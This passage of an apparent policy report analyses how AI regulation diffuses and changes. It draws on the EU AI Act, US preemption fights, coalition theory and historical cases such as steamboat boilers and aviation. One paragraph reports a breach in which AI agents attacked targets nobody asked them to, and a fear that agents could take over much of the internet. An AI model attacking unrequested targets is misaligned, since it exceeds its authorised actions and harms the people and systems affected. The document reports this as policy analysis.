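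Other countries have so far adopted the EU's categories more than its obligations. South Korea's law took effect almost two years before the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will apply, so its legislators can't have been copying a rule they had seen work. The delay also gives countries that are still deciding a reason to wait. But the AI Act faces a harder test than the GDPR did, because the GDPR built on European rules in force since the 1990s. If other countries still prefer softer laws after the AI Act's main duties have applied for several years, that will be much stronger evidence against the Brussels effect than what we have now.

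### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, federal preemption could stop state AI laws from spreading, as state preemption stopped local smoking rules. President Trump and his allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to impose it.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws, attached to a budget bill | The Senate votes it down, 99–1 |
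| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress leaves it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against "onerous" state AI laws | In effect, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | No statute by early December |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption | Leads to the FRONTIER Act |
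| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Not passed; a sponsor is revising it |

The executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with AI laws the administration considers onerous ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. This is milder coercion than the preemption Shipan and Volden studied, since a state can accept the loss of money or defend its law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI increasingly often six months later. Colorado did retreat after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over its AI act, before any court ruled. But it had already postponed the act before the order,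 so the lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

A statute would be far more effective. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft could override all three states' frontier laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists duties on transparency, "critical safety incident" reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organisations. The first three are the core of SB 53, which uses the same term for incidents. The term "independent verification organisations" also appears in SB 813, one of the two audit laws that California enacted in September. A proposal from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, combines similar duties with preemption of state rules on catastrophic risk.

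Federal legislators are copying state AI laws while trying to replace them. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) proposed that local smoking laws might either build momentum for a state law, like a snowball, or relieve the demand for one, like a pressure valve. Local laws spread to the state level in states with professional legislatures and strong health lobbies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*. State AI laws have influenced federal drafts but have not yet produced a federal law.

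The remaining dispute is whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would set a minimum, known as "floor preemption", and keep stronger state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that Keith covered that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. A minimum would give companies less consistency than they want, because any state could still set stricter rules. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the National Governors Association has proposed that the federal government handle national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children.

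### What diffusion predicts for AI

After a first government adopts a rule, several others should adopt similar ones within a few years, and the differences between the rules should then create pressure for a national standard. Frontier AI has gone through this sequence quickly, with three states enacting laws within ten months, but not quite in the predicted order. Senators voted on the moratorium before any state had a frontier law, when the complaints were mainly about Colorado's act and the hundreds of other state bills. Serious proposals for a national standard that imposed its own duties did come later, in 2026.

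Unless a federal statute blocks them first, at least six states will probably have laws by the end of 2028 that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. If fewer do, the first three laws reflected agreement among like-minded states rather than the start of a wider spread. At least one of the new laws will probably come from a Republican legislature. If Utah passes one and no other Republican state follows within two years, the adopting state's party matters less than the experiment with local officials implies.

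If Congress does pass a law, borrowed details such as the $500 million revenue threshold will be better evidence of diffusion than the law's main duties, because expert reports also recommend those duties. If Congress comes close to passing a law that bars new state rules but spares existing ones, state legislatures will probably hurry to pass theirs before the deadline, as North Carolina's localities did, which would increase the number of new state AI laws for a few months.

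## Coalitions and changes in basic policy ideas

The AI laws that states and countries have copied from each other share the assumption that companies may build more capable models as fast as they like and the law should manage the consequences. Copying can spread such rules, but it doesn't explain how governments come to abandon the assumption behind them. The political scientists Peter Hall and Paul Sabatier both explain changes of this kind as the result of contests between groups with different ideas.

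### Settings, tools and goals

In a 1993 article on British economic policy, Hall distinguished three orders of policy change, using state pensions as an example. If a government's goal is to relieve poverty among old people, a state pension is a tool for reaching it, and the amount paid is the tool's setting. A first-order change alters the setting, a second-order change alters the tool, and a third-order change alters the goals or their ranking.

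Britain made all three orders of policy change between 1970 and 1989. Each year's budget adjusted taxes and interest rates, which was first-order change. In 1976 the Treasury began to limit departments' spending in cash, after £4.9 billion of extra spending that published plans could not account for. This was second-order change, and officials designed it themselves with little outside pressure.

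The third-order change was the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. Followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes thought the private economy was unstable and that governments could keep unemployment down by adjusting taxes and spending. Monetarists thought the economy was mostly stable and that inflation came from letting the money supply grow too fast. After Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election, the main goal of policy changed from reducing unemployment to controlling inflation.

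The old Keynesian ideas had been in trouble for years. They relied on a trade-off in which inflation fell when unemployment rose, but in the 1970s both rose together. Hall calls this an anomaly, something the paradigm could not explain. The paradigm also led to mistakes. In March 1974 the Treasury raised taxes on companies, then had to give them emergency relief that autumn. In 1976 an attempt to lower the pound slightly started a run on it, and Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Governments also tried to hold down inflation by bargaining with unions over pay. This undermined part of the appeal of Keynesian policy, which was that it could steer the economy without interfering in individual wage deals.

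These failures started a contest over whose economic advice to trust. The Treasury had held a near-monopoly on economic expertise, but members of Parliament forced it to release its forecasting model. In 1977 the prime minister sided with the Bank of England against the Treasury on several questions. Newspapers, stockbrokers and new research institutes began to offer rival analyses. Thatcher adopted monetarism partly because it gave her party new reasons to want a smaller state and weaker unions. In office she put supporters of monetarism on the main economic committees, and by 1982 the Treasury's routines had changed too.

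Most government economists were about as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970. The change was therefore mostly not policy learning in the strict sense, because voters replaced the policymakers more than anyone persuaded them. Hall still calls the change social learning, because politicians and journalists were trying to solve a real problem as well as to win. Some policymakers had also changed their minds before 1979. In 1976 the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession.

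### Coalitions and their beliefs

Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, which dates from the 1980s, focuses on the people who promote such ideas. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs concern one field, including what causes its problems and who should deal with them. Secondary beliefs cover details such as a reporting deadline. People change secondary beliefs fairly readily, but they seldom change policy core beliefs and hardly ever change deep core beliefs. They also tend to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than those opponents really are, a tendency known as the "devil shift".

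Because core beliefs change so slowly, Sabatier advised researchers to study a field for a decade or more. The framework has four routes to major change:

- a shock from outside the field, such as a recession or a change of government
- a shock inside it, such as a scandal or a policy failure
- learning, usually over many years
- a negotiated agreement, when rivals find a deadlock worse than a compromise

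Together, these routes cover almost anything that could happen, which makes the framework hard to refute. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues observe in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most studies that apply the framework to policy change describe a single case and confirm one or more of the routes. Dowding goes further, arguing in *The advocacy coalition framework* that most of the framework's hypotheses are relatively trivial and few have much evidence behind them. The framework is more useful for working out who is on which side and what would have to happen for one side to win.

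### How Americans stopped blaming the driver

Until the 1960s, American road safety policy dealt with roads and drivers and left car design to the manufacturers. Safety campaigners called the bad driver "the nut behind the wheel". Carmakers, insurers, the National Safety Council and a presidential committee promoted careful driving. The lawyer Ralph Nader later argued that the industry paid for this work because it was cheaper than making safer cars, according to *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history (Weingroff, 2021).

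The rival view came from research on injuries, which treated the injury as a separate event from the crash. Engineers could therefore prevent injuries even when crashes still happened. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. They had landed on something that gave way and spread the force of the impact. A car's interior could in principle do the same for its passengers. In the 1950s DeHaven's group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on crashes to find out which parts of a car injured people.

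Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but the car sold badly and the industry concluded that safety did not sell. In April 1959 Nader and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a future senator, published separate articles arguing that carmakers knew how to build safer cars. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Public Roads found that most accidents involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability. This was an anomaly for those who blamed accidents on careless drivers, because more lectures on careful driving were unlikely to help.

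Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on auto safety in March 1965. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) counts 11 hearings over the next year, with 46 witnesses and 1,600 pages of testimony. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to look for information that would discredit him, and in February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate building. When Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed". The head of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing in March. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill 76 to 0 and the House passed it 317 to 0. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, giving federal officials the power to set safety standards for every new car.

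In Sabatier's terms, the change combined learning with an inside shock. The subject was already on the agenda when the scandal broke, since Johnson had sent Congress a proposal a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. The scandal probably helped make the law stronger than that proposal. No single crash had comparable influence, although nearly 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

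This was a third-order change, though a borderline one, because the overall goal was still fewer deaths and vehicle standards were a new tool for reaching it. But the immediate aim changed from preventing crashes to preventing injuries in crashes, and public safety now ranked above carmakers' freedom to design as they pleased. Authority also shifted when Johnson put William Haddon, a public health physician, in charge of the new standards. A few years later, the head of the highway administration proposed moving Haddon's former bureau out of the agency, and later recalled that the bureau's staff had "a different frame of mind".

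The change came almost seven and a half years after the two articles of 1959, 24 years after DeHaven's study, and less than 18 months after Ribicoff's first hearing. There is some evidence that opponents learned. The Levin Center quotes Robert Lutz, who worked at General Motors at the time, as saying fifty years later that there was "definitely a role for government in auto safety", though he still disliked Nader.

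### The AI coalitions

People who argue about AI policy fall roughly into four groups, going by what they have published.

Some people want governments to stop or slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their central belief is that nobody knows how to control such systems, so building one is itself dangerous. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A second statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The bill from Sanders and Casar also aims to stop or slow development.

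Others accept that companies will build very capable models and want special rules for those models, such as testing, audits and incident reports. The sponsors of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take this view. So does Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A third group puts present harms first. When the 2023 letter appeared, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it distracted from the harm companies were already causing by exploiting workers, appropriating data and concentrating power. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability. Laws on hiring software and biased decisions, like Colorado's original act, suit this group better than rules about catastrophes do.

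The last group thinks that most new AI regulation would do more harm than good, for two reasons. The first is the risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The second is that rules would slow the United States down and let China win the AI race. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. These reasons fit together awkwardly, since the leading companies suspected of manipulating the rules are also the ones the country would rely on to beat China.

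These groups overlap. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Many supporters of regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. For example, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. The first three groups can often agree on secondary matters such as incident reporting, which may be why such laws have passed. This grouping is based on public statements, which can show shared beliefs, but Sabatier's coalitions must also act together over many years, and most of these groups have had only about four years to do so.

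### The companies' proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the second group moved towards the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the Hugging Face breach a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The breach therefore mattered more than the Senate's reaction suggested, because it helped prompt the industry warnings that senators responded to.

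Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology in bacteria. The new plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits with government help, and there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

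On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies, control the overall pace of development, and set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Under that limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits the same day.

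Anthropic recommends a waiting period of 60 days, but its own is 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic gave something up to take these steps, so they are better evidence of a changed belief than an essay is. But the gap also shows why the company thinks a voluntary rule won't be enough.

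Sacks objected in September that companies worried about their own models should slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, than on government approval. He called the alarm "a panic" in a CBS News interview (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He described the November plan as regulatory capture.

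This has some merit. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that the leaders would keep their lead. Karpf, a critic from the other direction, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. But the waiting period would bind the leading companies first, and they have the most new models to hold back. The limits on CFCs were also right even though DuPont, which supported them, benefited from them.

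Product liability is a serious alternative for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can pay for. It is much weaker for the kind of attack Amodei described, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and leave investigators unsure which model was responsible. If he is wrong about that risk, liability looks much more attractive than a government power to delay research. Sacks and Amodei therefore disagree more about how serious the risk is, which is a policy core belief, than about which policy tool to use.

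The companies may be poor advocates for their own plan. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials in October were losing patience with AI leaders and treating them as a political liability. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Has any government begun to limit development?

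Most recent changes in AI policy are first-order or second-order in Hall's scheme.

| Change | What it altered | Order |
|---|---|---|
| The EU postpones its high-risk duties (2026) | A date | First |
| New York requires incident reports in 72 hours, against California's 15 days (2025) | A deadline | First |
| The EU adds duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Whether the law covers models as well as uses | Second |
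| Illinois requires outside audits (2026) | The tools | Second |
| President Trump revokes Biden's order and opposes state laws (2025) | The ranking of speed above caution | Arguably third |
| Sanders and Casar propose to ban superintelligence (2026) | Whether companies may build it at all | Third, if it became law |

The entry on Trump is debatable. Federal documents from 2016 to 2020 already treated realising AI's benefits as the main problem, so the 2025 change may have restored an older priority.

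Limiting development means restricting how capable a model may become, or how fast a company may improve it, before anyone uses it. The EU has come closest with its AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the model is for. Such models face stricter duties, and the Commission can have them restricted or withdrawn from the market. The United States has limited AI development abroad since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

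None of the main AI policies so far amounts to a new goal. No major government seems to have put a binding limit on how capable its own companies' models may become, though the EU has moved part of the way by regulating models as well as uses. The EU's AI Act applies to models on its market and exempts research and testing before release. The American chip controls are meant to keep a rival behind, while American companies go as fast as they can. China's rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. California makes developers publish their own safety plans and follow them, but doesn't tell them when to stop. The White House Accord is voluntary.

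### Seeing a shift while it happens

A third-order change is much easier to identify once it is over. In Hall's own example, Labour began to experiment with monetary targets in 1976, three years before Thatcher took office, and by 1985 her government had almost abandoned strict targets because officials found them unworkable. An observer in either year could reasonably have thought that no paradigm had changed. The lasting change was the priority given to controlling inflation.

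Pemberton and Oliver argue in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* that a failed paradigm may be only partly replaced, and that arguments inside the administration can matter as much as elections. Failure may also bring no new paradigm. The 2008 financial crisis was as bad an anomaly for the prevailing economic ideas as inflation had been for Keynesians, yet those ideas largely survived.

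Large changes can also come in small steps. Wisconsin required seat belts in new cars from the 1962 models, and in 1964 Congress ordered safety standards for cars that the federal government bought. Both measures seemed minor until the 1966 act made them look like steps towards a larger change. The EU's rules on AI models may likewise become a first step towards limiting development, or they may remain product regulation. Hall thought that first-order and second-order changes do not by themselves add up to a third-order change, but the car case makes this less certain.

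### What the model predicts for AI

In both Britain and the car case, authority moved to people with different ideas around the time the goal changed. American authority over AI has only partly moved. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), but the president and his advisers remain. If the model is right, the United States will not adopt a binding rule before 20 January 2029 that lets the government stop or delay the development of an American company's AI system on safety grounds. If Trump signed a compulsory waiting period while the same people were still advising him on AI, that would count against the model.

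A worse breach than July's could bring such a rule sooner. If the model is right, the breach would first discredit the current advisers, and they would leave or AI policy would move to another agency before the law passed. If the law passed first, a simple model in which disasters lead directly to new laws would explain it better.

Meanwhile, the coalitions will probably keep agreeing on disclosure, audits and incident reports, because these require nobody to give up a core belief. If limits on development take as long after the 2023 open letter as car standards did after the 1959 articles, they will arrive in the second half of 2030, though one precedent is a weak basis for a date. By Sabatier's standard, nobody can judge which coalition has won until 2033.

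## The models tested on four past technologies

It will take years to find out which model is right about AI, but we already know what governments did about older technologies. Steamboat boilers killed thousands of people, while embryo research harmed nobody in any obvious way. Aviation companies asked for rules, and social media companies mostly resisted them. These are the models' expectations:

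| Model | Trigger | Delay | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | A sudden, visible disaster | Up to about 18 months if a bill is ready | Narrow, aimed at the last disaster |
| Policy windows | A problem, a proposal and a favourable mood coincide | Short once all three are present | Whatever the waiting proposal contains |
| Friction and punctuation | Demand finally exceeds the cost of acting | Long and hard to predict | Large |
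| Gradual change | Gaps and deadlines in existing law | Short, with frequent further steps | Small |
| Expert networks | Experts agree while officials are uncertain | Short once experts agree | Close to the experts' advice |
| Diffusion | Another government's rule | A few years after the first adopter | Similar to the original |
| Coalitions and paradigms | People with different ideas gain authority | A decade or more | A new goal |

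### Steamboat boilers

After the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, the US House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about boilers, and the proposal lapsed when the session ended. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House then ordered an investigation, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments.

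Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. From 1831 to 1836 the institute's researchers tested such theories, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry. They proved that the hydrogen theory was wrong and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

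The Senate passed a safety bill in early 1838. On 25 April the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, puts it at 136. The House passed the bill after the explosion, and it became law on 7 July.

The law was weak. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to check the boilers. Mashaw (2008) explains that the act set no standard for a sound boiler, and that captains could choose the most lenient inspector along their route. Negligent engineers could face manslaughter charges, but federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years, and juries were reluctant to convict. The Waterways Journal counts at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths from 1841 to 1848.

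In 1848 the commissioner of patents reported to the Senate on these failures. He wanted Congress to rely mainly on insurers and lawsuits, but Congress used the evidence to write a stricter law. The act of 30 August 1852 paid inspectors salaries, so they no longer competed for fees. It required them to license engineers and pilots and to test boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Nine supervising inspectors could make further rules. A Senate committee had recommended many of the technical requirements in 1840.

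Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law had a measurable effect on safety but the 1838 law did not. From 1853 to 1860, steamboat explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers averaged about 63 percent below the earlier trend. Better pumps and boiler parts also came into use around 1850, so the law may not account for the whole drop. Travel had also been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, long before any federal rule.

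This is one of the clearest examples of policy learning in the cases, and Congress learned more from the failure of the first law than from the explosions. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke went further and argued that explosions overcame a belief that the federal government should not interfere with private business, which would be a change of paradigm. Mashaw finds the evidence weak, because members of Congress hardly questioned their power to regulate steamboats when they passed the two laws.

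### Aviation

Part of the aviation industry had asked for a federal air law for years before Congress passed the first one. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes early airlines with poor aircraft, no liability insurance and a sceptical public. Several bills failed, partly because manufacturers distrusted each other and defenders of states' rights opposed federal control. In 1925 Congress let private companies carry airmail, which gave large investors a reason to want reliable rules.

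In 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed, and General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect. Mitchell's allies wanted a single department for all military and civil aviation. President Coolidge, who thought this costly and unnecessary, asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. It proposed a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department and no separate air department. The Senate passed a bill in December, and Coolidge signed the final act the following May. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had long campaigned for federal rules, wrote much of the House version and became the first head of the new aviation branch.

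The airship crash helped open this window, but it had little to do with licensing civilian pilots. As with Kefauver's drug bill, the remedy came from people working on a different problem.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put civil aviation under an independent authority with control over fares and routes. A 1935 airliner crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting had prompted a Senate investigation, but the authority was given control over fares and routes more because the airlines wanted protection from ruinous competition. The government had already taken over traffic control centres that, according to ATC History's *FAA History*, the airlines had set up.

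By the 1950s the system was failing. FAA World's *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (1983) reports 65 mid-air collisions in the five years before 1955, which few people noticed because they involved small planes. In January 1956 a group appointed by President Eisenhower warned that the risk of collision had become critical. On 30 June two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard.

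Funding rose almost at once. The government had thought $5 million enough to modernise the airways, but the sum more than tripled the next year and was 25 times as large the year after. Creating a new agency took longer. Edward Curtis, an adviser to Eisenhower, proposed one in May 1957, but Senator Mike Monroney did not introduce the bill until 21 May 1958, the day after another collision. Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon crash.

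The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the Grand Canyon collision a major factor in the agency's creation. *Air Law*, a law review comment from the time, gives more weight to two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958. The act's contents partly support *Air Law*, since the act put military and civilian flights under common control, and both planes at the Grand Canyon were civilian. But Curtis had proposed common control before the 1958 collisions, so they explain when the act passed better than why it included that measure.

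### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. IVF produced embryos outside the body, and the main dispute was whether it was moral for scientists to experiment on them.

In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Its report of July 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, helped explain the reason for the limit. At about 15 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first trace of a body, and soon after that it can no longer split into twins. The committee disagreed about the morality of embryo research, and three of its sixteen members opposed all of it, but the limit gave inspectors a rule they could check.

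Ministers did not act on most of the Warnock report for years. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until time ran out. Scientists then licensed themselves through a voluntary authority and joined patients in a campaign called Progress, which emphasised preventing inherited disease. On 19 April 1990 doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid such diseases. Four days later the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November, more than six years after the report, and kept both the licensing authority and the 14-day limit.

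Parliament acted much faster on surrogacy, which the Warnock committee also considered. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a British woman had given birth to a baby for a couple who paid an agency. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy that July. The scandal led quickly to a law because the committee had already recommended a ban and few members of Parliament wanted to defend the agencies. There was also a proposal on embryo research, but its supporters needed five years to win a majority.

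### Social media

Facebook started in February 2004, when American and European laws already shielded websites from much of the liability for what users posted. The harms of social media were harder to count than deaths from boilers. Researchers still disagree, for example, about how much it damages children's mental health.

A clear disaster did produce one law very quickly. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. Within three weeks Australia's parliament made it a crime for platforms to fail to remove such videos promptly.

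General laws took longer. The EU proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020 and adopted it in October 2022. The act kept platforms' existing protection from liability but added duties, including a requirement that the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create for society. In Britain, campaigners drew attention to Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm. The government published its plans in April 2019, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until September 2023. The act's central idea, a duty of care, came partly from Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who had adapted it from workplace safety law.

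Australia set a minimum age of 16 for many social media accounts in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. More than 140 academics and other experts had urged the government not to impose a ban. Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans before the limit took effect on 10 December 2025, so they can't have learned from its results.

The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In April 2025, Congress passed the narrower Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a general law on platforms' duties to their users.

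### Scoring the models

A model fits the timing of a case if it explains why the rules came when they did, and fits the content if it explains what they required or how large the change was.

| Timing | Steamboats | Aviation | Embryo research | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Partly: the Moselle hurried a bill, but earlier explosions brought no law | Partly: crashes explain 1958 better than 1926 | Fails: no disaster | Partly: fast after Christchurch, slow elsewhere |
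| Policy windows | Fits: a bill was ready in 1838 | Fits: plans were ready in 1925 and 1958 | Partly: a proposal waited six years for support | Partly: fits Australia, but not the US in 2024 |
| Friction and punctuation | Partly: explains the wait, not the dates | Partly: explains the failed bills, not the dates | Fails: a government with few obstacles waited | Partly: fits the US, but the EU beat Britain |
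| Gradual change | Fails: explosions continued for years under a weak law | Partly: frequent changes, but a long wait for the first law | Fails: ministers waited for a new act | Partly: old law stayed in place for years |
| Expert networks | Fails: advice from 1840 waited until 1852 | Partly: fast in 1926, slow in 1956–58 | Fails: six years from report to act | Fails: experts disagreed |
| Diffusion | Fails: early state laws had little influence | Fails: Europe had acted years earlier | Fails: no foreign law set the date | Partly: age limits began to spread |
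| Coalitions and paradigms | Fails: no change of power explains either date | Fails: the same president changed course in each case | Fits: a coalition built a majority | Partly: campaigners needed years |

| Content | Steamboats | Aviation | Embryo research | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Partly: the target was explosions, but experts chose the remedies | Partly: 1958 dealt with collisions, 1926 mostly did not | Fails: no disaster | Partly: the 2019 law fits, the general laws do not |
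| Policy windows | Fits: Congress used older proposals | Fits: Morrow's and Curtis's plans | Fits: Warnock's plan | Partly: the EU wrote much of its law afresh |
| Friction and punctuation | Partly: a long wait first produced a weak law | Fits: large new agencies and a jump in funding | Partly: a large act, but designed in 1984 | Partly: large acts in Europe, narrow ones in the US |
| Gradual change | Fits: each act built on an older one | Partly: the 1958 act replaced an agency | Partly: the act took over a voluntary scheme | Fits: the EU added duties to old law |
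| Expert networks | Fits: tests and standards followed the science | Partly: experts advised, but a banker led the 1925 board | Fits: the licensing body and the 14-day limit | Partly: true in Britain, not of Australia's age limit |
| Diffusion | Fails: Congress designed its own system | Fails: the plans were mostly American | Fails: the plan was British | Partly: copied age limits, but different general laws |
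| Coalitions and paradigms | Partly: Burke sees a new goal, Mashaw does not | Fails: the goals stayed much the same | Partly: one side won, using Warnock's compromise | Partly: platforms gained duties but kept much of their protection |

For each of the four technologies, a model gets two points for a fit and one for a partial fit, so the maximum score is 8. Policy windows score 6 on timing, and no other model scores more than 3. Policy windows also lead on content with 7, but expert networks and gradual change score 6 each. Expert networks score only 1 on timing because experts in these cases usually had an answer ready long before politicians wanted it.

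The policy windows model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to say afterwards that the mood was unfavourable in 1985 and favourable in 1990. The Senate vote on children's online safety is a stricter test, since the problem, the bill's text and its support were all visible before the outcome was known. Kingdon's framework would have suggested that a law would soon follow, but none did. Friction explains this better, because the House leadership did not have to allow a vote.

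The steamboat case also supports the focusing-events explanation less than it appears to. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 14 explosions on the western rivers in 1838 and 16 in 1852, so a law passed on almost any date would have followed an explosion within a few months. The Moselle explosion is better evidence, because the Senate had passed the bill before it and the House acted only afterwards.

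The models explain the cases best when combined. Experts and officials build up proposals, often by finding faults in older rules, and a disaster, a scandal or a campaign then creates demand for one of them. Friction determines whether that demand is enough to get the proposal adopted. Congress had to act twice on boilers because it first acted before it knew how to inspect them properly.

### Would other cases give a different answer?

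AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that campaigners used to argue for rules on other technologies. AI Impacts says it studied some of the cases only lightly, and a list of famous warnings over-represents events that had consequences. But the list includes three cases unlike the four above.

In Europe, public opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved a modified crop. Governments stopped approving new modified crops, although the EU's scientific advisers had mostly found them safe. The policy window model fits this case well, but the expert network model fails to predict the content of the policy.

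Experts played a larger part in American medical research, but much of their advice came after a scandal and a new law. In 1972 the press revealed that doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis to study the disease. Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later, and a commission that the law created then wrote the principles.

Covid-19 shows that the link between harm and policy can be weak. Millions of people died, and one disputed theory is that the virus came from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on risky virus research by late 2023. President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, after a change of government, and coalitions explain that timing better than the pandemic does.

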